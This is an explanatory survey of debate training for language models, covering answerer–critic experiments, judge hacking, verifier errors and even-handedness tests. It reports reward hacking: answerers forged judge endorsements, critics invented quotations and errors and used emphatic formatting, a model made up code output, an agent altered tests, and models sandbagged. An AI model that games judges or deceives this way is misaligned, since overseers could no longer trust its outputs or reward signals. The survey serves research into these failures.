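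A programming experiment in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) shows that wrongly rejecting correct programs can do little harm. When the checker accepted 5% of wrong programs, the peak test score was 0.896 with half of the correct programs rejected and 0.892 with only 5% rejected. When the checker rejected half of the correct programs and accepted half of the wrong ones, so that it accepted both kinds at the same rate, the peak was 0.781. Most of these settings had only one run, so small differences between them mean little.

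### When the ranking breaks down

The gap between T and F can never be larger than T, because F cannot go below zero. Learning therefore nearly stops when a critic gets almost every correct solution rejected, even if the judge never accepts a wrong one. Rad and colleagues' formula describes the direction of learning at each moment, but a critic in training keeps changing both rates, so accuracy that is still rising at the end of a short run could level off or fall later.

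The ranking also needs right and wrong solutions to the same question. An answerer that is right 95% of the time on equally hard questions would get all eight solutions in a group right about two-thirds of the time. Any differences in reward within those groups would come from luck or style, so training on them could only teach the answerer to withstand the critic's objections. Real questions differ in difficulty, which makes uniform groups more common. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, looked at about 25,000 groups of eight solutions from a small Qwen model, graded by simple programs. Between 65 and 67% of the groups had eight identical rewards, and therefore no ranking, compared with the 9 to 10% expected if all questions were equally hard.

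A judge's errors are a more serious problem if they depend on something the answerer can control. Rad and colleagues corrupted rewards at random, but a critic's success depends on how a solution looks. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add and subtract decimals, using deliberately faulty checkers. When a checker rejected correct answers in one common format, the model learned to avoid that format and ended up about as accurate as usual. When a checker accepted any answer containing a certain word, final accuracy varied with the word. Gupta and Joshi report 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a sound checker. The model rewarded for "python" had learned to write code and make up the code's output.

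The critic in Wells and colleagues' experiment mostly caused wrongful rejections, the less harmful kind of error. But an answerer could learn to avoid rejection by making every solution look like a formal proof. If wrong solutions written that way were rejected less often than correct but brief ones, the ranking would favour the wrong solutions.

The curves that Wells and colleagues plotted are enough in principle to check whether the gap stayed positive. They show the answerer's accuracy c, the judge's agreement with the ground truth, A, and the share of correct solutions it rejected, which gives T. If every verdict is either acceptance or rejection, the missing rate is

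F = 1 − (A − cT)/(1 − c)

The estimate becomes unreliable when the answerer is nearly always right. At 95% accuracy, an error of one percentage point in A shifts F by 20 points. Developers could measure F much more reliably by showing the judge a set of wrong solutions to problems with known answers, along with the current critic's objections, throughout training.

### Other reasons accuracy might have risen

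Qwen models can improve on MATH even when the reward contains no information. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised the score of an earlier model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points on a 500-question sample of MATH, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The causes are disputed. One possibility is that the model had already seen many of the questions. Another, proposed in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), is that some random updates happen to strengthen useful behaviour the model was already capable of.

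This effect may have been small for Wells and colleagues, who used a version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math gained only marginally from the same kind of training, and random rewards did little for a Llama model or made it worse. The effect also doesn't readily explain why debate beat consultancy. A run with random rewards would show how much of the rise in each curve required a judge.

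Kenton and colleagues note that Qwen3-30B could already solve most of MATH and judge the solutions well. They think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the improvement could then come from the model learning to finish within the limit, which even a poor judge can reward because unfinished solutions are easy to spot.

The lead over consultancy is also less certain than it looks from the curves. Wells and colleagues say they were partly aiming for a positive result and had worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts. They saw similar results in other runs but did no larger analysis. They also didn't test a frozen critic, so the improvement over consultancy may come from having any objection to read rather than from training the critic.

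### Possible repairs

Developers might decide not to fix the critic, since they would normally release only the answerer. Wells and colleagues acknowledge the argument that a dishonest critic is acceptable if the solutions keep improving. That argument is harder to accept when one network plays both roles, because the training that teaches the critic to bluff also changes the model that people will use.

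One repair Wells and colleagues propose is a large penalty for the critic whenever the answerer can identify an objection as spurious. This depends on someone reliably recognizing spurious objections. Suppose, with invented numbers, that bluffing against a correct solution raises the critic's chance of winning from 0.1 to 0.7, while a genuine objection to a wrong solution raises it from 0.5 to 0.9. If the referee catches 30% of bluffs, the penalty must exceed 0.6/0.3 = 2 to make bluffing unprofitable. If the referee also mistakes 20% of genuine objections for bluffs, the penalty must stay below 0.4/0.2 = 2, or the critic will do better by not reporting real errors. No penalty meets both conditions. If the referee caught 60% of bluffs instead, any penalty between 1 and 2 would work.

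The Llama judge would be bad at checking whether objections are valid, since empty ones already fool it, and the answerer would learn to call every objection spurious. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by rewarding the critic only when an outside validator confirms the flaw it has named. The method is meant for free-form writing that has to satisfy too many requirements to check one by one, so having the critic choose which to check saves work. It can't help with an objection that no available validator can assess.

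The instructions in Elasky and colleagues' experiment implied that the critic would be rewarded for agreeing with the judge's final verdict. That reward would not solve the problem either, because a persuasive critic can change the verdict first and then agree with it.

Simultaneous closing statements, the other fix that Wells and colleagues suggest, would stop the critic from tailoring its last attack to the answerer's latest reply. But a critic that has pretended to agree could still save its accusation for its closing statement, and the answerer would have to write its own statement without seeing that accusation. To prevent this, the judge would also need to ignore any objection first raised in a closing statement, or the answerer would need one more turn, and even then the critic would have no reason to be honest.

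The researchers also suspect that changing the question they gave the judge might reduce the hacking. The judge chose among three possible verdicts on a solution's validity. If it were told to consider only the final answer, complaints about incomplete proofs would no longer work, at least with a judge that follows the instruction. Kenton and colleagues took a blunter approach and limited how many words the critic could use.

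Wells and colleagues do not know whether such changes would produce a robust game or leave developers patching one exploit after another. They expect changes to the turn order and the judge's task to matter more than better prompts, whose influence may fade over a long training run. Their worry about repeated patching fits one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, in which researchers retrained a judge to resist phrases that had fooled it. The retraining prevented all eight training collapses those phrases had caused, but another search found new phrases that made the retrained judges accept between 8.75% and 31% of wrong answers.

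## A critic trained together with the answerer: Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more encouraging result than Wells and colleagues had. They too trained an answerer and a critic on mathematics against a weak, frozen judge, but the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer than they did without a critic. Their critic also learned to bluff. Their experiment differed from the earlier one in several ways, including harder questions, stronger models and a word limit for the critic.

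The questions resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for secondary-school students. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class served as both answerer and critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 67% of the held-out questions on its own. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the run the judge was weaker at the task than the model it graded.

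### One training step

The model reads a question, reasons privately and writes a visible solution that ends in a boxed final answer. The same model then receives the question, the visible solution and a prompt to act as the critic. It again reasons privately, then writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge reads the question, solution and critique eight separate times and decides each time whether the final answer is correct. It is instructed to ignore persuasive language and warned that the critic has to look for flaws even in correct solutions.

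If r is the share of votes for the answerer, the answerer earns r and the critic earns 1 − r. The two rewards always add up to 1, which makes the game constant-sum. Subtracting a half from each would make it zero-sum without changing what either player should do. Penalties then apply for breaking the rules. A reply in the wrong format gets a negative reward whatever the judge decides, and a critic that exceeds its word limit loses an amount proportional to the excess:

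critic's reward = 1 − r − λ × (words over the limit)

Forty extra words are therefore worth writing only if they lower r by more than 40λ. Private reasoning doesn't count toward the limit, so the critic can search for errors at length but has to present them briefly.

For each question, the model trains on one randomly chosen turn, so about half of every batch trains it to write solutions and the other half trains it to write critiques. Both halves update the same weights.

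In a longer version of the game, the answerer reads the critique and writes a rebuttal before the judge votes. The answerer receives reward r for both the solution and the rebuttal. Because there are three turns to train, only about a third of the batch goes to the solution. After training, developers would keep only the answerer's first turn, so users would never see a critique or a rebuttal.

### Peak accuracy and what happened after it

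| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Ground truth | 1 | 77.3% |

The ground-truth run shows roughly how much a perfect judge could have achieved. Debate recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

of the difference between the judge alone and that ceiling.

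Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than the judge's alone, but they acknowledge that this overstates the certainty. The calculation treats several solutions to one question as independent, although they tend to be right or wrong together. If they carried only a quarter as much information as the same number of independent solutions, the probability would be about 93%. The 45% is even less certain. The published error bounds imply a range of roughly 15% to 75%, and the ceiling comes from a single run. Using each run's best moment may also favor debate, because its long plateau provides more moments to choose from.

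What happened after the peak matters more than the two points. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. A developer without an answer key would see only the reward and would keep training a model that was getting worse. Under debate, accuracy levelled off, so training for too long did little harm.

To track the judge, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when the verdicts match the truth perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated to it. Let T again be the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts, and F the share of wrong ones. Then

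MCC = (T − F) × √[c(1 − c) / (a(1 − a))]

where c is the share of all solutions that are correct and a is the share that the judge accepts. MCC therefore has the same sign as the gap T − F, which sets the direction of learning when the judge's errors are random. With the judge alone, MCC fell steadily, while under debate it stayed level for much longer.

Some of that stability may come from slower training. For debate, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the model, to a quarter of the baseline's. Only half of each debate batch trained the solutions, so the baseline answerer, which faced no critic, had more opportunity to learn tricks in the same number of steps. Slower training is probably not the whole explanation, because it alone should have produced about the same peak accuracy as the baseline. Training the baseline at the lower rate would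 show how much the learning rate matters.

The researchers also checked whether the answerer and critic had stopped learning. Win rates can stay flat when both improve together, so they matched each answerer against critics from slightly earlier and later in training, and did the same for each critic. The answerer kept improving until about 40% of the way through training, and the critic until about 25%. They saw no clear sign of the two cycling through strategies that beat each other in turn.

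### What the answerer learned with and without an opponent

When trained without a critic, the answerer learned to include made-up endorsements in its solutions, written as if by the judge or by "Bob", the paper's name for the critic. About 90% of solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The answerer also used authoritative language and unjustified shortcuts, and sometimes declared the problem flawed.

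In one example, a boss puts nine numbered letters, in order and one at a time, on top of a secretary's pile, and the secretary types from the top. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The answerer counted the 128 possible subsets of letters 1 to 7 and assumed that letter 9 comes first. But the secretary may have already typed letter 9, or the boss may deliver it at any time in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, and adding these up over all 128 subsets gives 704. The answerer added remarks such as "Bob can't find flaws" and "Easy win" to its solution, and the judge accepted the solution after repeating its argument almost step by step.

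The judge's replies became more superficial during training, although its weights never changed. They shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

Tricks like these also work on new questions. With ground-truth rewards, the model earned much more on its training questions than on new ones. With a judge's rewards, that gap was much smaller, and cutting the training data to a fifth widened it less than it did with ground-truth rewards. Kenton and colleagues' explanation is that a weakness in the judge can be exploited on almost any question, while mathematical skill is more specific.

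An answerer trained with a critic did not develop the same hacking behaviours, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes called problems flawed. The critic could be useful even within its word limit. In one debate, the answerer had to find the smallest value of an expression and gave about 15.86. The critic pointed out that this value relied on a borderline case that no positive numbers can satisfy. The judge worked through the algebra, confirmed the objection and rejected the solution. The true minimum is about 15.97, so a judge that checked only whether the answer looked plausible would have had little reason to reject it.

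### A weaker judge, and players told to mislead it

The researchers also tried a judge with its reasoning switched off and its reply limited to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. This judge's verdicts were best, and the answerer was most accurate, when the judge saw a critique followed by a rebuttal. A critique without a rebuttal ranked second, and the solution alone ranked last. With the standard judge, the rebuttal had not helped in preliminary runs.

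The rebuttal may have helped because the critic now relied mainly on bluffs that this judge believed, such as inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the answerer had misread the question. An answerer with a second turn can reply that it never wrote the quoted line, which even a weak judge can check. But the rebuttals had flaws too, including bold text, capitals and accusations against the critic.

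Training with the weak judge and a rebuttal produced an answerer nearly as accurate as training with the standard judge and a critique alone. MCC also fell at a similar rate in both cases, though it started lower with the weak judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level. This fits the earlier explanation of the gap, in which a small gap only slows learning.

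These runs provide some support for using rebuttals in training, even though Elasky and colleagues found that later speeches barely affected verdicts on untrained models. They also suggest that the benefit depends on the judge being weak, so developers would have to test the rebuttal turn with their own judge before adding it.

In another set of runs, the prompts instructed the players to be dishonest. The answerer had to give a wrong final answer and make it convincing. At first it did so, sometimes clumsily. One solution showed that its method had found no valid number, then gave 1,024 as the answer. Another included the sentence "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". But training raised accuracy to about the same peak as with the normal prompt, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win the judge's votes than defending a mistake.

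The misleading prompt told the critic to defend wrong solutions and attack correct ones. Only the instruction to defend wrong solutions conflicted with the critic's reward, because 1 − r rewards it for getting a solution rejected, whether or not the solution is correct. With the weak judge, the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge's verdicts got worse. The answerer still improved about as much as it did against a critic with the normal prompt.

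Kenton and colleagues call prompted dishonesty a relatively mild test. Training can easily remove the effect of an instruction, but a model that acquired a dishonest goal through training might behave differently.

### Alternatives that did not help

One alternative was to show the judge two solutions to the same question and reward the one it preferred. The answerer learned to hack this judge faster than the ordinary one, although a correct solution might be expected to expose a wrong one beside it. The judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. This setup also differs from a both-sides check, in which the two arguments always defend different answers. If each solution independently had a 70% chance of being correct, both would be right or both wrong in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pairs. The judge would still have to choose a winner in those pairs, so the reward could only teach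 style.

The researchers also had the answerer divide its solution into short numbered steps. This produced a lower peak and a faster decline, possibly because the formatting took effort away from the mathematics. Debate that allowed draws did no better than the judge alone.

Neither did debate with a frozen critic in the preliminary runs. Those runs used critics accessed through an API, so they may have differed from the jointly trained critic in other ways besides being frozen. Other experiments offer cleaner comparisons, but they used something more reliable than a persuadable judge to check the work.

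Wu and colleagues trained a critic to propose tests that a program might fail. When they froze the critic, the share of its tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, because the answerer learned to avoid what the critic tested for. The share stayed above 39% for a critic that kept training. When the task was to write biographies, the model included 17.8 correct facts per biography with the frozen critic and 21.6 with the one that kept training. A slightly higher share of its facts were correct with the frozen critic (82.5%, compared with 81.7%), partly because it wrote less.

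Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, studied critics that advise an AI agent on how to improve a failed attempt. Freezing the critic lowered a 4-billion-parameter agent's scores by 5.5 to 14.3 points across four tasks. On two of them, the agent scored lower than one trained without a critic. The agent's typical mistakes had changed during training, so the frozen critic's advice no longer fitted them. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) gives the same reason for alternately updating the critic and the answerer on tasks without checkable answers.

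In their post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues hypothesize that strong optimization will exploit any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something is added to prevent it. A result from *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) fits less well with this and suggests that a frozen reward does not always fail quickly. A frozen critic supplied the reward directly, and its ability to rank correct solutions above wrong ones did not decline significantly over about 310 steps. However, that critic scored solutions instead of writing objections, and longer training might still have exposed weaknesses.

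### How the critic exploited the judge

Before the researchers added word limits, the critic's replies grew much longer, it won on almost every question, and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to verbosity bias, a judge's tendency to favour longer text.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured this bias in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* by having four AI judges compare summaries of news articles. The longer summary won 74% of the pairs in which the judge reached a decision. After they limited every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the longer one still won 57%, although winners were only about one word longer than losers on average.

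Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a close relative of the judge in the debate experiment. Soumik measured bias as the share of pairs in which the judge preferred one kind of text minus the share in which it preferred the other. Flash scored +0.24 for longer text but +0.72 for text with formatting such as bold type and bullet points, even when the content was identical. These studies had judges choose between two texts, so they don't directly measure how a long critique affects a verdict. But they suggest that a critic with a word limit could still easily influence the judge through formatting.

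When limited to 150 words, the critic used bold type and emphatic language and could occasionally dominate the game. Kenton and colleagues also describe critiques written in capitals, and demands that the judge reject a solution because of a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. Developers could automatically remove bold type and capitals before the judge reads the critique, but the critic could still exaggerate in plain text.

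Under the standard judge, the critic also made less crude objections, such as pointing to steps the answerer had skipped or complaining that the question was ambiguous, for instance about whether its numbers had to be real. These objections won a few votes but seldom a majority. The judge also rejected some bluffs outright. In one debate, the critic claimed to have found an "outcome-changing error" in a correct solution to a logarithm problem, but the judge derived the result again and found no error.

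Prompting did not keep the critic honest, because training rewarded only rejection. One prompt called the critic an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions, while another told it to give the strongest evidence against every solution. Both led to the same nitpicking. Early in training, critics often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end they rarely did.

The word limits might cause the judge to miss a flaw that the critic had found. A critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error, especially in a long piece of work by an AI agent.

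### Could developers reward honest critiques instead?

A developer who knows the correct answers could reward the critic for helping the judge reach the right verdict. Kenton and colleagues tested this by training only the critic, on solutions from a frozen model. In one version, the critic earned reward for correctly classifying each solution as correct or incorrect, and it learned this reasonably well. In the other, it earned reward for convincing a frozen judge of the correct verdict, and it improved slowly.

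So the critic could learn to recognize errors, but had trouble convincing the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy. Noise alone could be a serious obstacle. If a better critique raises the chance of a correct vote from 60% to 70%, that 10-point gain is smaller than the typical error in an average of eight independent votes, which is about 17 points. The trainer would need many comparisons to tell reliably which kind of critique was better.

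Even if a more honest critic found every error, a judge that could not follow its explanations would still give poor rewards, which would limit what the critic could achieve. A better judge might improve both the verdicts and the critic's training.

### Does it matter if the critic cheats?

Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players. They do not consider a lying critic a failure in itself, because users will see only the answerer's first turn. In their post, they compare the critic to a motivated defence lawyer, who has to make the best case whether or not the client is guilty. An aggressive critic forces the answerer to write solutions that are hard to attack.

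The results partly support this argument. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, but the answerer's accuracy stayed stable. Accuracy also rose against the critic instructed to mislead the weak judge.

But accuracy collapsed without word limits, so the critic's behaviour stops being harmless once it wins whether or not the solution is correct. A developer could detect the extreme case without an answer key because the answerer's reward would be near zero on almost every question. A critic that gets many, but not all, correct solutions rejected would be harder to detect. The researchers could tell their limits worked because they knew the answers to their mathematics problems. To tell the same on research or writing tasks, a developer would need a sample of work that someone had checked reliably.

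Because the critic and the answerer share weights, teaching the critic to bluff could also change the answerer. Kenton and colleagues want debate training partly because rewarding bad behaviour in one place can make a model behave badly elsewhere, as when a coding agent learns to alter the tests it is supposed to pass. Rewarding a critic for inventing quotations could have the same effect. It is some reassurance that the answerer's solutions from late in training did not contain the unopposed answerer's tricks. But the experiment didn't test whether the model had become less honest outside mathematics.

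The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was sound. A flawed derivation can still end in the right number, so after finding an error the judge may have to solve the problem itself. This loses much of the advantage of debate, which is supposed to let a weak judge settle a dispute by examining one step. Grading the reasoning could make the critic's objections more useful, but ground truth would be harder to obtain.

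### The price in training

Debate took more training steps to peak than training with the judge alone. Because the answerer and critic were both changing, the researchers needed a lower learning rate to keep training stable, which made each update smaller. Half of each batch also went to the critic, which developers would not deploy. If progress were proportional to the learning rate and the answerer's share of the batch, the answerer would need about eight times as many steps to progress as far, though real training rarely scales so simply.

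Using one network for both roles saves memory, but what it learns as critic may interfere with what it learns as answerer. Separate networks would avoid this but use twice the memory. Kenton and colleagues add that training several players makes the software more complicated and reinforcement learning harder to get right. They had to adjust the game repeatedly before it was balanced.

In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael made a similar point about the wider effort. Ordinary training methods have already received large investments, and debate may need comparable work and computing power before it can compete with them. He thought organizations that could supply a lot of both would be best placed to try.

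## Whether a model argues both sides equally well

Using one network for both sides and giving the two roles opposed rewards does not prove that both sides argue equally hard. A more direct approach is to ask a model for each side's case and compare the results. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a test called Paired Prompts that does roughly this for political topics. Anthropic uses the test to evaluate finished models and did not design it for debate training, but it shows how difficult it is to tell from reading the arguments whether a model put equal effort into both sides.

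### The Paired Prompts test

The prompts in each pair make the same request from two opposing political viewpoints, for instance about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and nine types of task, including persuasive essays, funny stories and evaluations of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two responses are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.

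| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Its own |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Its own |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Its own |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Its own |

A system prompt is the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts. Claude's includes an instruction to be even-handed, and Anthropic found that such prompts can noticeably change the results, so the ranking does not compare training alone.

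The grader also records refusals and whether a response acknowledges opposing views. Opus 4.1 acknowledged them in 46% of responses and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Acknowledging opposing views is probably good for a chatbot's users, but a debater with an opponent has less reason to make the other side's points.

The even-handedness score is the share of pairs that pass, so it doesn't show how lopsided the failures are or which side they favour. A model that failed 5% of pairs by favouring the same party every time would get the same score as one that failed 5% with its failures split evenly between the parties.

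### Where the graders disagreed

When Anthropic compared Sonnet 4.5's grades with those of other models, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Opus 4.1 on even-handedness for 94% of pairs and with GPT-5 for 92%. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Because most pairs pass, graders would often agree by chance. Two graders that each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them.

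An appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* examines the disagreements between Claude and GPT-5 as graders, using a sample of 250 prompts. The largest gap was in the scores for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed. In some of these, one response sounded helpful and neutral but said only that the issue was complex and people disagreed. In others, both responses were helpful but one was noticeably clearer and more persuasive.

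Part of the gap may be technical. Claude's grades came from the probabilities it gave to possible verdicts, which GPT-5 does not provide, so Anthropic could not set exactly the same pass mark for both. But the examples that Anthropic's staff found also show that the graders used different criteria. A developer checking whether a judge would hear two equally persuasive arguments could get different answers from the two graders.

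### Training for even-handedness

Anthropic also trains Claude to be even-handed, using reinforcement learning to reward responses that fit a written list of character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. As Anthropic describes it, this reward depends on how well a response fits the traits, whereas Paired Prompts compares two responses. The comparison can reveal that one essay contains much better evidence than the other, which the reward might miss because each essay may sound fair and restrained when read alone.

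Another trait begins, "I do not generate rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views". A model can follow this and still score well on Paired Prompts if it is equally restrained on both sides. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model would argue each side as convincingly as it can, which debate training requires.

Using the Paired Prompts score as a reward would be risky, because a model could close the gap between a strong essay and a weak one by making the strong one worse. A grader that also required both responses to be helpful would limit this, but GPT-5's grades show that a vague response can pass as helpful.

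### Scores in 2026

Newer models score close to the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. On 1,350 pairs, that is about 23 failures instead of 69. The improvement came from requests for funny stories that argue a political position and requests to convince the user of a given position. The second type is the closest of the test's tasks to debating. Refusals also fell, from 5.1% to 2.1%.

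Scores from different system cards are not strictly comparable. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that a small change to the grading software shifted earlier models' scores. Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 scored within about a percentage point of one another, and all three did better with extended thinking. In the 2025 test, extended thinking did not significantly improve scores.

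*Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that Anthropic announced a score of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in October. The site could not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that run. It wrote 36 pairs of its own and used a judge from another company. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 passed between 34 and 36 of them. Even a perfect result on 36 pairs is compatible with a true pass rate of about 90%, so the test supports a high score but can't confirm 99%.

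### Equal effort is different from equal strength

Suppose a model is asked to defend each of two answers, a and b. Let m be the strength of the best honest case available for an answer, and h the amount of that strength the model fails to deliver, whether from lack of skill or lack of trying. The argument that the judge reads has strength m − h, so the difference between the two sides is

(m for a − m for b) − (h for a − h for b)

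Matched effort makes the second bracket zero. The difference that remains comes from the answers themselves, and this is what a both-sides check is supposed to reward. Paired Prompts instead passes a model when the whole expression is close to zero. With invented numbers, and a as the true answer, the two standards can give opposite results:

| What the model does | Best case for a, for b | Held back on a, on b | Arguments delivered | Look equal? | Effort matched? |
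|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues both fully | 8, 5 | 0, 0 | 8, 5 | No | Yes |
| Falls equally short on both | 8, 5 | 2, 2 | 6, 3 | No | Yes |
| Holds back on the true answer | 8, 5 | 3, 0 | 5, 5 | Yes | No |

In the last row, a grader would see two equally good arguments, but the true answer has lost its whole advantage, so a judge reading them could do no better than guess which answer is true.

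Paired Prompts is more reasonable for the political questions Anthropic designed it for than for questions of fact. Many political disputes are about values, and both sides have serious arguments, so a much weaker essay for one side suggests that the model did not try as hard on it. On a question of fact, the false side may have no equally good case, and a model that always produced one would have to invent evidence for the false answer or leave out evidence for the true one. The same problem can arise in politics. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* mentions studies in which models that focused on factual accuracy appeared biased when the facts on a contested issue favoured one side.

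Even when the best cases for both sides are equally strong, a grader can compare length, tone and the number of sources more easily than it can notice a missing argument. In the earlier example of the two sisters, a model could defend each with 300 words and three genuine quotations, yet leave out the passage in which the elder sister seals the envelope. The essays would look balanced to a grader that had not read the story. A grader with the full text might notice the omission, but it could probably also answer the question without the arguments.

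Paired Prompts also does not measure how persuasive each argument is. That would require showing each argument to judges and recording how far their opinions moved.

### Arguing against one's own beliefs

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* shows that a quality grader and a debate judge can prefer opposite arguments. The researchers studied how well models argue for positions they do not hold. They started with 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, asked each of four models for its view five times, and then asked again in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which every model's view stayed the same.

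The four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini 2.0 Flash) then debated one another, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. In one format, both debaters wrote at the same time, each model argued both positions, and the judge read the speeches in both orders. In the other, the second speaker could read and answer the first speaker's argument in the same round.

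The researchers summarized the results with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of contests. All four models had higher ratings when they defended their own view, but the difference varied. When the debaters spoke in turn, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 had nearly identical ratings when defending their own views. Overall, o3 was rated 107.6 and Claude 6.0, because Claude did much worse when arguing against its own view.

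GPT-5 compared individual arguments that the same model had written for and against that model's own view. It more often preferred those against, rating them clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence (p < 0.0001 on each criterion). The researchers suggest that defending a position one rejects may take more work and produce more elaborate text, as lying can for people, but they do not know whether the comparison applies to AI. The two results also came from different judges, since Haiku decided whole debates while GPT-5 graded arguments taken out of them. A developer who measured only writing quality could have concluded that these models tried harder when arguing against their own beliefs, even though those arguments won less often.

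The advantage of arguing for one's own view may not come entirely from effort, because a model's consistent beliefs may also be easier to defend. One question was whether a judge should take a bribe to let a guilty defendant go, and almost any debater would find it harder to argue for taking it, whatever its beliefs. Haiku's own opinions may also have mattered, since it chose the same position in 84.5% of repeated trials on a question when the debaters spoke simultaneously. Swapping sides between models does not remove this problem if they all hold the same view. A cleaner test would have two models that disagree on a question defend the same position. Any difference could then come from their beliefs or their general skill, and a second question with the beliefs reversed would help separate the two.

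A model that can choose its side may not choose the one it believes in. When the researchers told the models that the judge's personality conflicted with the models' view, the models often defended the view they thought the judge would prefer. Without that description, they rarely changed sides.

Speaking second was also an advantage. Each pair of models held 290 debates in which they spoke in turn, so the second speaker should have won about 145 if order made no difference. It won significantly more in five of the six pairings. The second speaker had an extra chance to attack and the final word, so even equally skilled and motivated debaters would not have had equal chances of winning.

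### Ways to equalize effort

The experiments described so far suggest four methods, each of which removes some inequalities and leaves others.

| Method | What it makes equal | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights for both sides | General knowledge and ability | How well the model argues against its beliefs |
| Same token and sampling budget | Length and number of attempts | How much each side gains from them |
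| Swapped sides | Which debater gets the easier answer or speaking position | An answer that every debater argues badly still looks weak |
| Separately rewarded advocates | The incentive to win | How much each advocate can learn from its reward |

Using the same weights for both sides prevents one side from having a generally stronger model, but both copies then have the same errors. If the model is wrong about a question, the copy assigned to the true answer may argue for it badly, and the other copy may not detect how weak that argument is.

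An equal budget for both sides is easy to enforce, but it may help one side more than the other. Suppose each side uses best-of-N to pick from ten drafts. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation is 0.05 for the true answer's drafts and 0.15 for the false answer's, picking the best draft adds about 0.08 to the true answer's score and 0.23 to the false answer's. This could happen if every draft for the true answer used the same decisive quotation, while drafts for the false answer ranged from hopeless to plausible. Equal word limits can also favor one side, since explaining a subtle error may take more words than making it.

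Swapping sides makes comparisons between two models fairer, and averaging scores over both speaking orders can cancel an advantage for the last speaker. If the true answer scores 0.7 when its advocate speaks second and 0.5 when its advocate speaks first, the average is 0.6. But in a debate with replies, the advocates have to argue again in the new order, because rearranging the old speeches would put answers before the objections they respond to. Running each debate twice doubles the computation, and it cannot make up for an argument that neither model produced.

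Rewarding each advocate separately removes the incentive that a single writer of both sides has to weaken the rival case, but the advocates may still improve at different rates, as Google DeepMind's answerer and critic did. An advocate that loses with every argument it tries also gets little guidance about which arguments were better.

A developer could combine these methods by having one network write both cases with the same budget, earn a separate reward for each, and submit them simultaneously so that neither side has the last word. But this would not guarantee equal effort if the model were deliberately holding back. Research by Brown, Kirch and colleagues on models trained or told to underperform suggests that weak judges correct this slowly.

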